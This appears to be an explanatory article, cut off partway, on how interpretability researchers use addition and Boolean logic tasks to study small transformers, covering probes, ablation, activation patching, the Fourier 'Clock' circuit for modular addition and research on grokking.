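# Addition and Boolean logic as test tasks for studying how small language models compute

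## Why addition and logic are used, and how the experiments are set up

Addition and Boolean logic are common test tasks in mechanistic interpretability, the field of machine-learning research that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute internally. Both tasks are algorithmic, meaning that an exact rule determines the correct output from the input. Boolean logic uses two values, true and false (or 1 and 0), and operations such as AND, OR and NOT. A researcher gives a language model a prompt such as "12+34=" or "true and not false =", records the numbers the model computes internally as it produces its answer, and tries to reconstruct its method from them.

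The experiments use two kinds of small models. Some are transformers, the network design behind most current language models, that researchers train from scratch on one task alone. Others are openly available language models with up to about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), already trained on general text. These pretrained models use the same parameters for addition as for other text, so they may not use a method found in a transformer trained only on addition.

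This line of work goes back to the first attempts to explain language models part by part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists work on modular arithmetic and integer addition in toy models among the studies that extended circuit analysis from image networks to language.

### Reasons for the choice, and the case against it

The rule for addition fits in one line, whereas nobody can state the rule for most of what a language model does, such as writing the next sentence of a letter. From the addition rule, a researcher can label every input with the correct answer and with every intermediate quantity a method might use, such as the total of the units digits or whether the units column carries. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and 256 strings of eight bits, so researchers can test a model on all of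 them and measure its accuracy exactly instead of estimating it. When there are too many inputs to list, a few lines of code can generate as many as the experiment needs, with whatever properties it needs.

Researchers can also list candidate methods before examining the model. A model could add two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table of 10,000 entries, by adding columns and carrying, or by estimating the sum and using another mechanism to correct the last digit. These methods produce different errors. On 17+35, a model that adds the columns but drops the carry outputs 42, while one that estimates might output 51 or 53. A missing table entry would not lead to any particular wrong answer. The distinction between a table and a rule also matters outside arithmetic. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from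 the suspicion that language models are giant lookup tables, and reserve the highest of their three grades of understanding for a model that replaces memorized facts with a compact circuit connecting them. Part of their evidence is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply long after the model has fitted the training examples.

Finally, researchers can make the task harder one known step at a time, by adding a digit or a carry to an addition problem or an operator to a formula, and look for the corresponding change inside the model.

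Because their answers are known, these tasks are well suited to testing tools and training people, and some benchmarks of interpretability tools use networks with known logic circuits. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a series of small networks trained on toy tasks, such as counting the distinct symbols among ten, for readers to reverse-engineer. Professional researchers also use simple tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights held at zero and used several hand-crafted tasks to isolate the part of the model responsible for each.

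One argument against using such tasks is that a network trained on a single task may not resemble any model people care about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explains why the team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering for work tied to practical ends. It recommends that open-ended research begin in "robustly useful" settings, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception, and does not include toy models or tiny language models among them. The team considers these models so artificial that researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still accepts projects that use them if they have a convincing link to a goal that matters for advanced AI and an objective test of progress towards that goal.

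The Google DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers have made little progress in understanding. If so, a transformer trained only on addition could make networks in general seem easier to understand than they are, because it may have far fewer of these heuristics.

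How widely the objection applies depends on the universality hypothesis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) state it as the premise that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and they think efforts to understand large models would be practically doomed without it. Even if the hypothesis is true, generalizing from a network trained on sums to one trained on the web needs separate evidence, because their training data are not similar.

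Leo Gao, the sparse-weights paper's first author, defends small models on other grounds in a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who know why a method works can better tell when it will stop working, and that future systems will probably look unlike present ones. Rigorous study of small models might also reveal recurring motifs that make the next larger models easier to study. He concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

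*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on an algorithmic task. ARC counts a network as explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from its weights, without simply running it on samples. This worked for a 10-parameter network that finds the second-largest (that is, the smaller) of two numbers. Its weights implied an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers could say what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute, mostly running maxima of the inputs, but most of the other 11 were too densely connected to interpret. These three are recurrent networks,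 which read their input one number at a time, so the figures do not carry over directly to transformers. They do show that researchers can find a network's main mechanism and still be far from accounting for its behaviour. Most research on addition claims only to have found the main mechanism.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to inferring how language models add from how a small network adds. It applies much less to using sums to test whether a method of analysis works. The DeepMind team itself holds that when a model is far from future systems, most findings about it are valuable chiefly as evidence about methods. Studies of arithmetic in pretrained models fall somewhere in between, because the model was not built for the experiment but no safety case depends on how it adds two numbers.

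### What happens to "12+34=" inside a transformer

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text it processes. With one token per digit, "12+34=" becomes six tokens: 1, 2, +, 3, 4 and =. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and usually also marks the token's position in the sequence. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

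A layer has two parts, an attention module and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Writing h for the stream as it enters the layer, Barez and colleagues give the update as

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It takes dot products between the query at one position and the keys at others, divides them by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values with those weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the querying position. In the usual design for text generation, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The stream at "3" therefore contains nothing about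 the "4" that follows, and any step that needs both numbers in full has to happen at "4" or later.

Suppose an attention head at "=" puts weight ½ on the "2" and ½ on the "4", and the values are proportional to the digits. Its output then represents 3, half the total of the units column. A head like this can average digits and, with rescaling, add them. With fixed weights, it cannot compute whether the total exceeds nine, because that requires a nonlinear function and a weighted sum is linear.

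The MLP supplies the bend. It processes each position separately through a row of neurons, by the formula W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are constants and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If s is the total of the units digits, two neurons are enough to detect a carry:

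carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10).

For 2+4 the total is 6 and both terms vanish. For 7+5 it is 12, and the formula gives 3 − 2 = 1.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream at "=" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the model produces the answer one digit at a time, "4" should get the highest logit. The model then appends "4" to the prompt and runs again to produce "6".

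The analysis is feasible because the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so the logit of "4" splits into a contribution from each of them. Layer normalization, a rescaling step inside most transformers, complicates this. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input it amounts roughly to multiplying by a constant, and researchers who train their own small models sometimes leave it out.

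### From XOR to a full adder

Addition and Boolean logic are closely related. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, written a ⊕ b, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR is also addition modulo 2, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 2: 0+1 leaves 1, and 1+1 = 2 leaves 0. Taking the XOR of all the bits in a string gives the string's parity, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s.

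Modular addition discards what ordinary addition has to pass on. When two binary digits add up to 2, the column shows 0 and a 1 goes to the next column. This 1 is the carry. A full adder is the standard circuit for one column. It takes digits a and b and an incoming carry c, and produces

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c and carry = ab ∨ c(a ⊕ b),

where writing two bits side by side means AND and ∨ means OR. The carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are.

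In the binary sum 11 + 01 (three plus one), the right-hand column has digits a = 1 and b = 1 and incoming carry c = 0. Its sum bit is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, and it carries because ab = 1. The middle column has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Its sum bit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, and although ab = 0, it carries because c(a ⊕ b) = 1. In the third column both digits are 0, so the incoming carry gives 1, and the result is 100 (four). The middle column's digits total only 1, so it carries only because it received a carry. Decimal columns whose digits total nine pass on carries in the same way, so the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs.

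A few ReLU neurons are enough for each gate. For bits a and b:

| a | b | AND = ReLU(a+b−1) | OR = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1) | XOR = ReLU(a+b) − 2·ReLU(a+b−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three ReLU neurons can implement a full adder. For input bits a, b and c, let t = a + b + c. The carry is then ReLU(t−1) − ReLU(t−2), and the sum bit is ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t−1) + 2·ReLU(t−2), which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 as t goes from 0 to 3. A single MLP can therefore add one binary column if attention has already moved the three bits to one position, though training may not find a solution like this.

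A single linear threshold unit can compute AND and OR but not XOR. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. With both weights set to 1, θ = 1.5 gives AND and θ = 0.5 gives OR. For XOR, with weights u and v, the input (0,0) must give 0, so θ ≥ 0. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so u > θ and v > θ. Adding these gives u + v > 2θ, which is at least θ because θ ≥ 0. But the input (1,1) must give 0, which requires u + v ≤ θ, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions. Barez and colleagues mention an early study of such limits, Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on what particular network designs can and cannot represent, which contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

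### Choices in the set-up

A researcher who trains a transformer from scratch controls the whole setup, including the number of layers, the vocabulary, and which sums occur and how often. The aim is usually to find the smallest network that still solves the task. Retraining it from different random starting weights shows whether it learns the same method each time. None of this is practical with a pretrained model. Its tokenizer and training data are already fixed, and arithmetic is a small, unevenly spread part of that data. It may also store features in superposition, representing more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The researcher can choose only the prompts, and usually starts by finding a format in which the model reliably gives the right answer.

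"12+34=" can be split into six tokens, as above, or into four (12, +, 34 and =). With one token per number, "12" and "13" start out as unrelated symbols, and any order among their embeddings comes from training. The vocabulary needs an entry for every number, which limits the range. The input also has no digit columns, so the network doesn't particularly need to carry. With one token per digit, ten symbols are enough to write numbers of any size, but the network has to line up the columns and handle carries between them. Because the two formats pose different problems, we shouldn't expect them to produce the same circuit.

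The order in which the model writes the answer's digits also matters. In the normal order, the answer to 17+35 begins with 5, which includes the carry from 7+5, so the model needs that carry before it has written the ones digit. In general, it has to work out every carry that affects the first digit before writing it, within a fixed number of layers. If the output is reversed, the model writes 2 and then 5, so it can add from right to left, as children learn to do in school.

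To check whether a model has learned a rule or memorized answers, researchers hold back some inputs from training and test on those. If 12+34 is in the training set and 34+12 is in the test set, a network that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer the test question from memory. Random sampling also produces very few long carries. Two random digits total ten or more with probability 0.45 and exactly nine with probability 0.1, so a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all four remaining columns of a five-digit sum occurs with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about once in 22,000 sums. A model could fail on every such case and still look almost perfect, so researchers should sort the test sums by the carries they need. A harder test withholds whole lengths. For example, a model trained on sums of up to five digits is tested on six-digit sums. Success on this kind of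 test is called length generalization.

The last part of the setup is the matched pair, two prompts that differ in one fact and as little else as possible. For example, 12+34=46 and 17+39=56 have the same tens digits in their inputs and the same units digit in their answers, but only the second has a carry, which makes the answer start with 5 instead of 4. Anything inside the model that differs between the two runs could be where the carry is represented, although the different units digits in the inputs will also cause differences.

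### Reading a value and testing whether it matters

The simplest way to look for the carry is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal values. The researcher records the residual stream at "=" for a few thousand sums, labels each record "carry" or "no carry", fits the classifier on some records and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means a linear classifier can recover the carry from the stream.

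A successful probe does not show that the model uses the value being probed. For example, a model's residual stream might store the two units digits as quantities in separate directions, without the model ever working out whether their sum exceeds nine. A linear probe can add the two quantities and compare the total with 9.5, so it will predict the carry correctly every time even though the model never computed it. This happens less easily with XOR, which is not linearly separable, so no linear probe can read a ⊕ b from a stream that stores a and b in two separate directions. A successful XOR probe is therefore better evidence that an earlier layer combined the bits. However, a layer of random nonlinear neurons can also make XOR readable by accident, so the result must be compared with a probe on an untrained network.

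Even when a model computes a quantity, it may not use it to produce the answer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe may detect a quantity that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect a property that merely correlates with the intended one, or may be flexible enough to extract a pattern from noise. Researchers can check for the second problem by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy. If the real probe scores 97% and the control 55%, the 42-point difference can be attributed to the representation. Barez and colleagues advise using probes as a source of hypotheses and testing these by intervention. Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar standard from philosophy, reporting accounts on which an internal feature represents something only if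 it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour.

In ablation, the crudest intervention, researchers remove a component's contribution or replace it with an uninformative value, then see what the model can no longer do. If switching off one head ruins the units digit but leaves the tens digit intact, this suggests that the head helps compute the units digit. Setting an output to zero may give later layers a value unlike any they received in training, and the damage may come from that unfamiliar value rather than from losing the component's contribution. Researchers often substitute the component's average output instead. An average over addition prompts still carries the information that the prompt is a sum. Leo Gao reports that his team averaged over the entire pretraining data, which removes that information and makes the test somewhat stricter.

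Activation patching is more precise. It copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Let 12+34= be the clean prompt and 17+39= the corrupted one, and measure the logit of "4" minus the logit of "5". Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the clean run, which means odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of "4" over "5", and −2.0 in the corrupted run, about 7 to 1 the other way. Now run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one MLP at "=" with its value from the clean run. If the difference rises to 2.5, the share of the gap that this one value recovers is

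(2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Barez and colleagues call the averaged version of this measure counterfactual effect recovery. They point out that it can go above 1 or below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ. The scores are also not shares of a fixed total, so two components can each score 0.75.

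Logic gates show why the direction of copying also matters. Suppose the answer depends on two components joined by OR, both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one. Copying either component's clean value into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying either corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing, because the other component is still on. If the components are joined by AND, copying one clean value doesn't restore the answer, but copying one corrupted value is enough to destroy it. An experiment in a single direction can therefore miss components that matter. Real models contain backups of this kind. The DeepMind team lists self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a damaged one, among the reasons causal interventions fail to give clean information.

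A refinement called path patching replaces the value that one component passes to one other, without changing what the first component passes to any others. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on the task. They either test connections one at a time and drop those with little effect, or use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

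A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it accounts for that behaviour. To test it, researchers usually keep the circuit, overwrite everything outside it with values from corrupted runs, and compare the result with the full model. The circuit is sufficient if performance survives, and necessary if removing the circuit destroys performance. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

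A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also checks the explanation of what each part does. If a component is claimed to hold only the carry bit, replacing its value on 17+39 with its value on 28+45, which also carries, should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the component holds other information too. Few explanations do well on tests this strict. According to Leo Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures devised so far, so the field uses weaker ones.

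Researchers disagree about whether circuits explain what a model computes, even in sparse-weights models, where conditions are favourable. Leo Gao says that the circuits in these models explain a behaviour with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas a well-known 2022 circuit for a similarly difficult task in an ordinary model used over two dozen whole attention heads. Barez and colleagues accept the ablation results as confirming that the sparse circuits are necessary and sufficient. But Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's actual computations.

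Both findings can be right, since a circuit may reproduce a model's answers using a different method. For example, XOR can be computed as the remainder of a + b after division by 2, or as "a or b, but not both". The two methods agree on all four inputs, so outputs alone can't show which one a model uses. An experiment can tell them apart by changing an intermediate value, which is the sum a + b in the first method and the bit for "both" in the second.

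## Addition modulo a prime in a one-layer transformer

Addition modulo any prime P works the same way as addition modulo 2. With P = 113, for example, 50 + 80 is 17, the remainder after dividing 130 by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer from scratch on this task and worked out from its weights how it does the addition. Later studies of modular addition usually start from their account.

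The prompt has three tokens, a, b and "=", and the model gives its answer at "=". Nanda and colleagues chose P = 113, which makes 12,769 ordered pairs. They trained on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. The one-layer model has a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads, an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons and no layer normalization. Training lasted 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and minimized the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The optimizer, AdamW, applied a weight decay of 1, which here shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. A large weight therefore persists only if it keeps reducing the training loss.

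### Adding numbers by adding angles

We can place the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle, with n at the angle 2πkn/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. Each step from n to n+1 turns the point by k/113 of a full circle, and 113 steps bring it back to the start. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. This needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because a sum and its remainder after division by 113 are at the same point on the circle.

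Nanda and colleagues found that their model does this at several frequencies at once. Write w for 2πk/113. The embedding turns a and b into the Fourier features cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine these by the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output matrices then score every candidate answer c by a third identity:

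cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo 113. The logit of c is the sum of the scores from all the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock algorithm.

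Take a = 50, b = 80 and k = 14. Dividing 14 × 50 = 700 by 113 leaves a remainder of 22, so the point for 50 lies 22/113 of the way round the circle, at about 70°. The point for 80 lies at about 328°. Their cosines and sines are (0.341, 0.940) and (0.849, −0.528), so the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of about 38°, the angle of the point for 17, which is the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113.

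One frequency is enough to rank 17 first, but only just. At frequency 14, the numbers 9 and 25 are each 1/113 of a turn away from 17 and score 0.998. Every other frequency has the same problem with a different pair of numbers, because 113 is prime. To put the logit of 17 ahead of the logit of 25 by 10, the model would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, and weight decay works against weights that large. Adding frequencies helps because their near misses fall on different numbers. The model in the paper uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, a simplification, they score four candidates as follows:

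| Candidate c | k=14 | k=35 | k=41 | k=42 | k=52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The best-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. Their scores are now 2.41 below the score for 17, so multiplying the scores by about 4 is enough to give 17 the same lead of 10.

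### Where the multiplication happens

The identities need products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and an attention head with fixed weights can only produce weighted sums. In this model the attention weights depend on the inputs. In each head, the weight that "=" gives to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

with constants α and β and a single frequency per head. This formula explains 98–99% of the variance in the weights. In two of the heads, the values that these weights multiply are themselves waves of the same frequency (35 in one head, 52 in the other), so the output contains the products. The remaining two heads have opposite patterns whose weights add up to almost exactly 1. Together they only add a further copy of the embeddings to the stream. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads make up for it.

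The MLP has to supply the other products. How a ReLU neuron can help to multiply is easier to see in the networks of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which have a single row of hidden neurons and no attention. After training on all pairs modulo 23, each neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) for one frequency and some phase φ. If the neuron squared this input, the result would include

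2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b)).

The first term on the right is the wanted wave, shifted by 2φ, and the neuron's output weights have a phase of 2φ, which undoes the shift. The unwanted terms largely cancel because the phases of the many neurons are spread evenly around the circle. ReLU does not square its input, but it equals (x + |x|)/2, and |x|, like x², is symmetric about zero. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| or x² in the trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which lack this symmetry, it fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 possible answers.

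### The evidence for the method

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic structure throughout the model. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, showed that the embedding matrix has substantial components at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies. Attention weights and neuron activations rise and fall regularly as a and b change. The logits have 20 sizeable wave components, all of them products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but periodicity alone doesn't show that the model uses what it represents. For example, later parts of the model make no significant use of the embedding's sixth frequency.

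More direct evidence comes from the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank is approximately 10, so only ten directions in neuron activation space have much effect on the answer. These are a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies, and a matrix built from them alone differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Five coefficients, one per frequency, account for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

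These measurements establish what the MLP passes on and what the output weights do with it, but not how the MLP computes those values. They also leave out the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Ignoring that part is reasonable because replacing it with its average left accuracy unchanged, although the loss tripled from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷.

Most individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons contain almost only that same frequency, which suggests that the model runs five calculations in parallel. However, the fit is a correlation, and the other 79 neurons fall below the 85% threshold.

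The ablations test whether the model depends on these structures. Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for the model's answers. The improvements are small in absolute terms, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means that the model gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999%.

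Most of these ablations act on the neurons' outputs or on the logits, so they test the end of the calculation more strictly than the middle. A network that computed cos(w(a+b−c)) in a different way could pass many of them, and researchers have since described one such method, the Pizza algorithm.

Four more training runs from other random starting weights gave the same result, with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run. He et al. offer an explanation for this variation. In their simpler networks, all frequencies grow at once inside each neuron, and the one that comes to dominate happened to start with a large magnitude and well-matched input and output phases. Their proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input.

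Nanda and colleagues also varied the prime, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. Every model that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the method, but the fit was sometimes worse. One model, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and its cosine waves explained 64% of the variance in the logits.

### Grokking and the two progress measures

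The model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early on, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this behaviour, called grokking, in 2022. The exact definition varies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

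During the wait, the model changes in ways that accuracy does not show. Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, so they could look for its parts in earlier versions of the model. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies. It shows how well the model would do using only the Fourier method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorized table of answers is spread over all frequencies and should survive that deletion, so a rising excluded loss means the model has come to depend on the Fourier method even for pairs it had memorized.

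The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the model comes to rely on a Fourier circuit instead of memorized answers for the training data, while the training loss hardly changes. Test accuracy remains low because the memorized answers still interfere. Manually removing the frequencies that the circuit does not use improves accuracy on unseen pairs, even before training removes them in the cleanup phase. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and then drops sharply in cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues attribute both phases to weight decay. The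 Fourier circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, and once the circuit works, weight decay removes the memorized answers.

Their other experiments support this explanation. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the model never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise. Models that trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, while those that trained on 10% or 20% did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Only the table grows with the number of examples, so with enough data the circuit is the smaller solution from the start. For P = 53, where the table is small, the model generalized only after the researchers raised the weight decay to 5.

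The progress measures have a weakness as a warning system because calculating restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the fully trained network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### What work from 2026 confirms and revises

The best-supported claim is that the network makes progress while its accuracy on unseen pairs is still low. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this without Fourier analysis in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They projected the vectors that enter the final layer onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and recorded the smallest number that kept the answer classes linearly separable. A lower number means a better-organized representation. In addition modulo 113 and two other tasks, the number was already falling before grokking began, and 5–50% of its total drop on test data came in that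 period. This contradicts a strict reading of an earlier theory, under which features stay nearly fixed until grokking starts.

Chou and colleagues also found that, before grokking, updates to the final layer favoured the training examples over the test examples. This adds a second source of delay, because a network may have useful features before its output weights use them properly.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the same lag directly. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and followed them over a window of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. The training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals they fitted a new output layer to the current features, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates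 before the network's own output layer did. One-layer transformers at P = 89 and 113 also generalized while their training loss was rising. The optimizer was unusual in taking steps of the same length however small the gradient was, so the exact timing may not carry over to ordinary training.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* goes further, arguing that grokking only sharpens a method the network already has. This 2026 study found that in ordinary ReLU networks, a neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, as the angle-addition method requires. This held even when the training data contained too many wrong labels for the network to generalize. Idealized networks that the researchers built from these phases reached 95.8% accuracy, while the original networks had scored 0.40%. The phases evidently contained the information, but the researchers supplied the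 clean waves themselves, so the result does not show that the original networks were carrying out the method in any useful sense.

The division between circuit formation and cleanup looks less general. A network that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2, also went through three stages, but the order of events was different. After memorization, test loss fell sharply while the weights were still growing. In this stage the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the competing frequencies, so circuit formation and cleanup happened together. Weight decay became the main force only from about step 10,000, slowly bringing test accuracy towards 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' model, by contrast, the total weight was falling well before the test loss dropped.

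In the same experiment, the network learned slightly more than a lookup table of the training pairs during memorization. At the end of that stage, it also answered a test pair (a, b) correctly if (b, a) was in the training set, but it failed on all other test pairs.

Researchers have also tried to calculate how long the delay should last. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the formula

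delay ∝ (1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²),

where ‖θ_mem‖² and ‖θ_post‖² are the sums of the squared weights in the memorizing and the generalizing solution, and γ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. This puts Nanda and colleagues' explanation into numbers, up to a constant factor.

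Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed the weight decay at many different points before the network generalized, then restored it. Early on, the size and direction of the change had no consistent relation to when the network generalized. Later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay reliably sped up generalization and weaker decay delayed it. They saw this pattern in modular addition and two other tasks. In one of these, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value until the network generalized. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights as a whole must shrink before the network can generalize. On that task, a version of restricted loss gave almost no warning of generalization, because it began to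 fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss.

The clearest revision is that models can generalize without weight decay if their architecture is changed. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, kept P = 113 and trained on 30% of the pairs, but modified the transformer. One version rescales the residual stream to length 1 at every step and normalizes the output weights, so the model cannot store information in the length of a vector. At the lower of two learning rates, ordinary transformers needed 54,160 epochs on average to generalize. The rescaled ones needed 2,480 without weight decay, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Another version is an ordinary transformer except that "=" always gives equal attention to all three tokens. All ten runs of this version reached 100% on the test pairs without a long delay. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies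 preserved over 99% of the accuracy in successful runs, so these models still rely on a Fourier circuit.

A model can therefore learn the circuit without memorizing first, and only some architectures need weight decay to learn it. Both points are consistent with what Nanda and colleagues observed in their own model. The rescaling does not help on every task. On the composition of permutations of five objects, where order matters, the rescaled models generalized in none of ten runs, while ordinary transformers generalized in eight of ten.

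### Using the same addition module for variables

A network with a working circuit for modular addition might reuse it when addition is only one part of a larger task. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a small transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where the answer is 36. The model has to find the value of b and then add 19, modulo 59. The task has twelve variables, and a sum may contain none, one or two of them.

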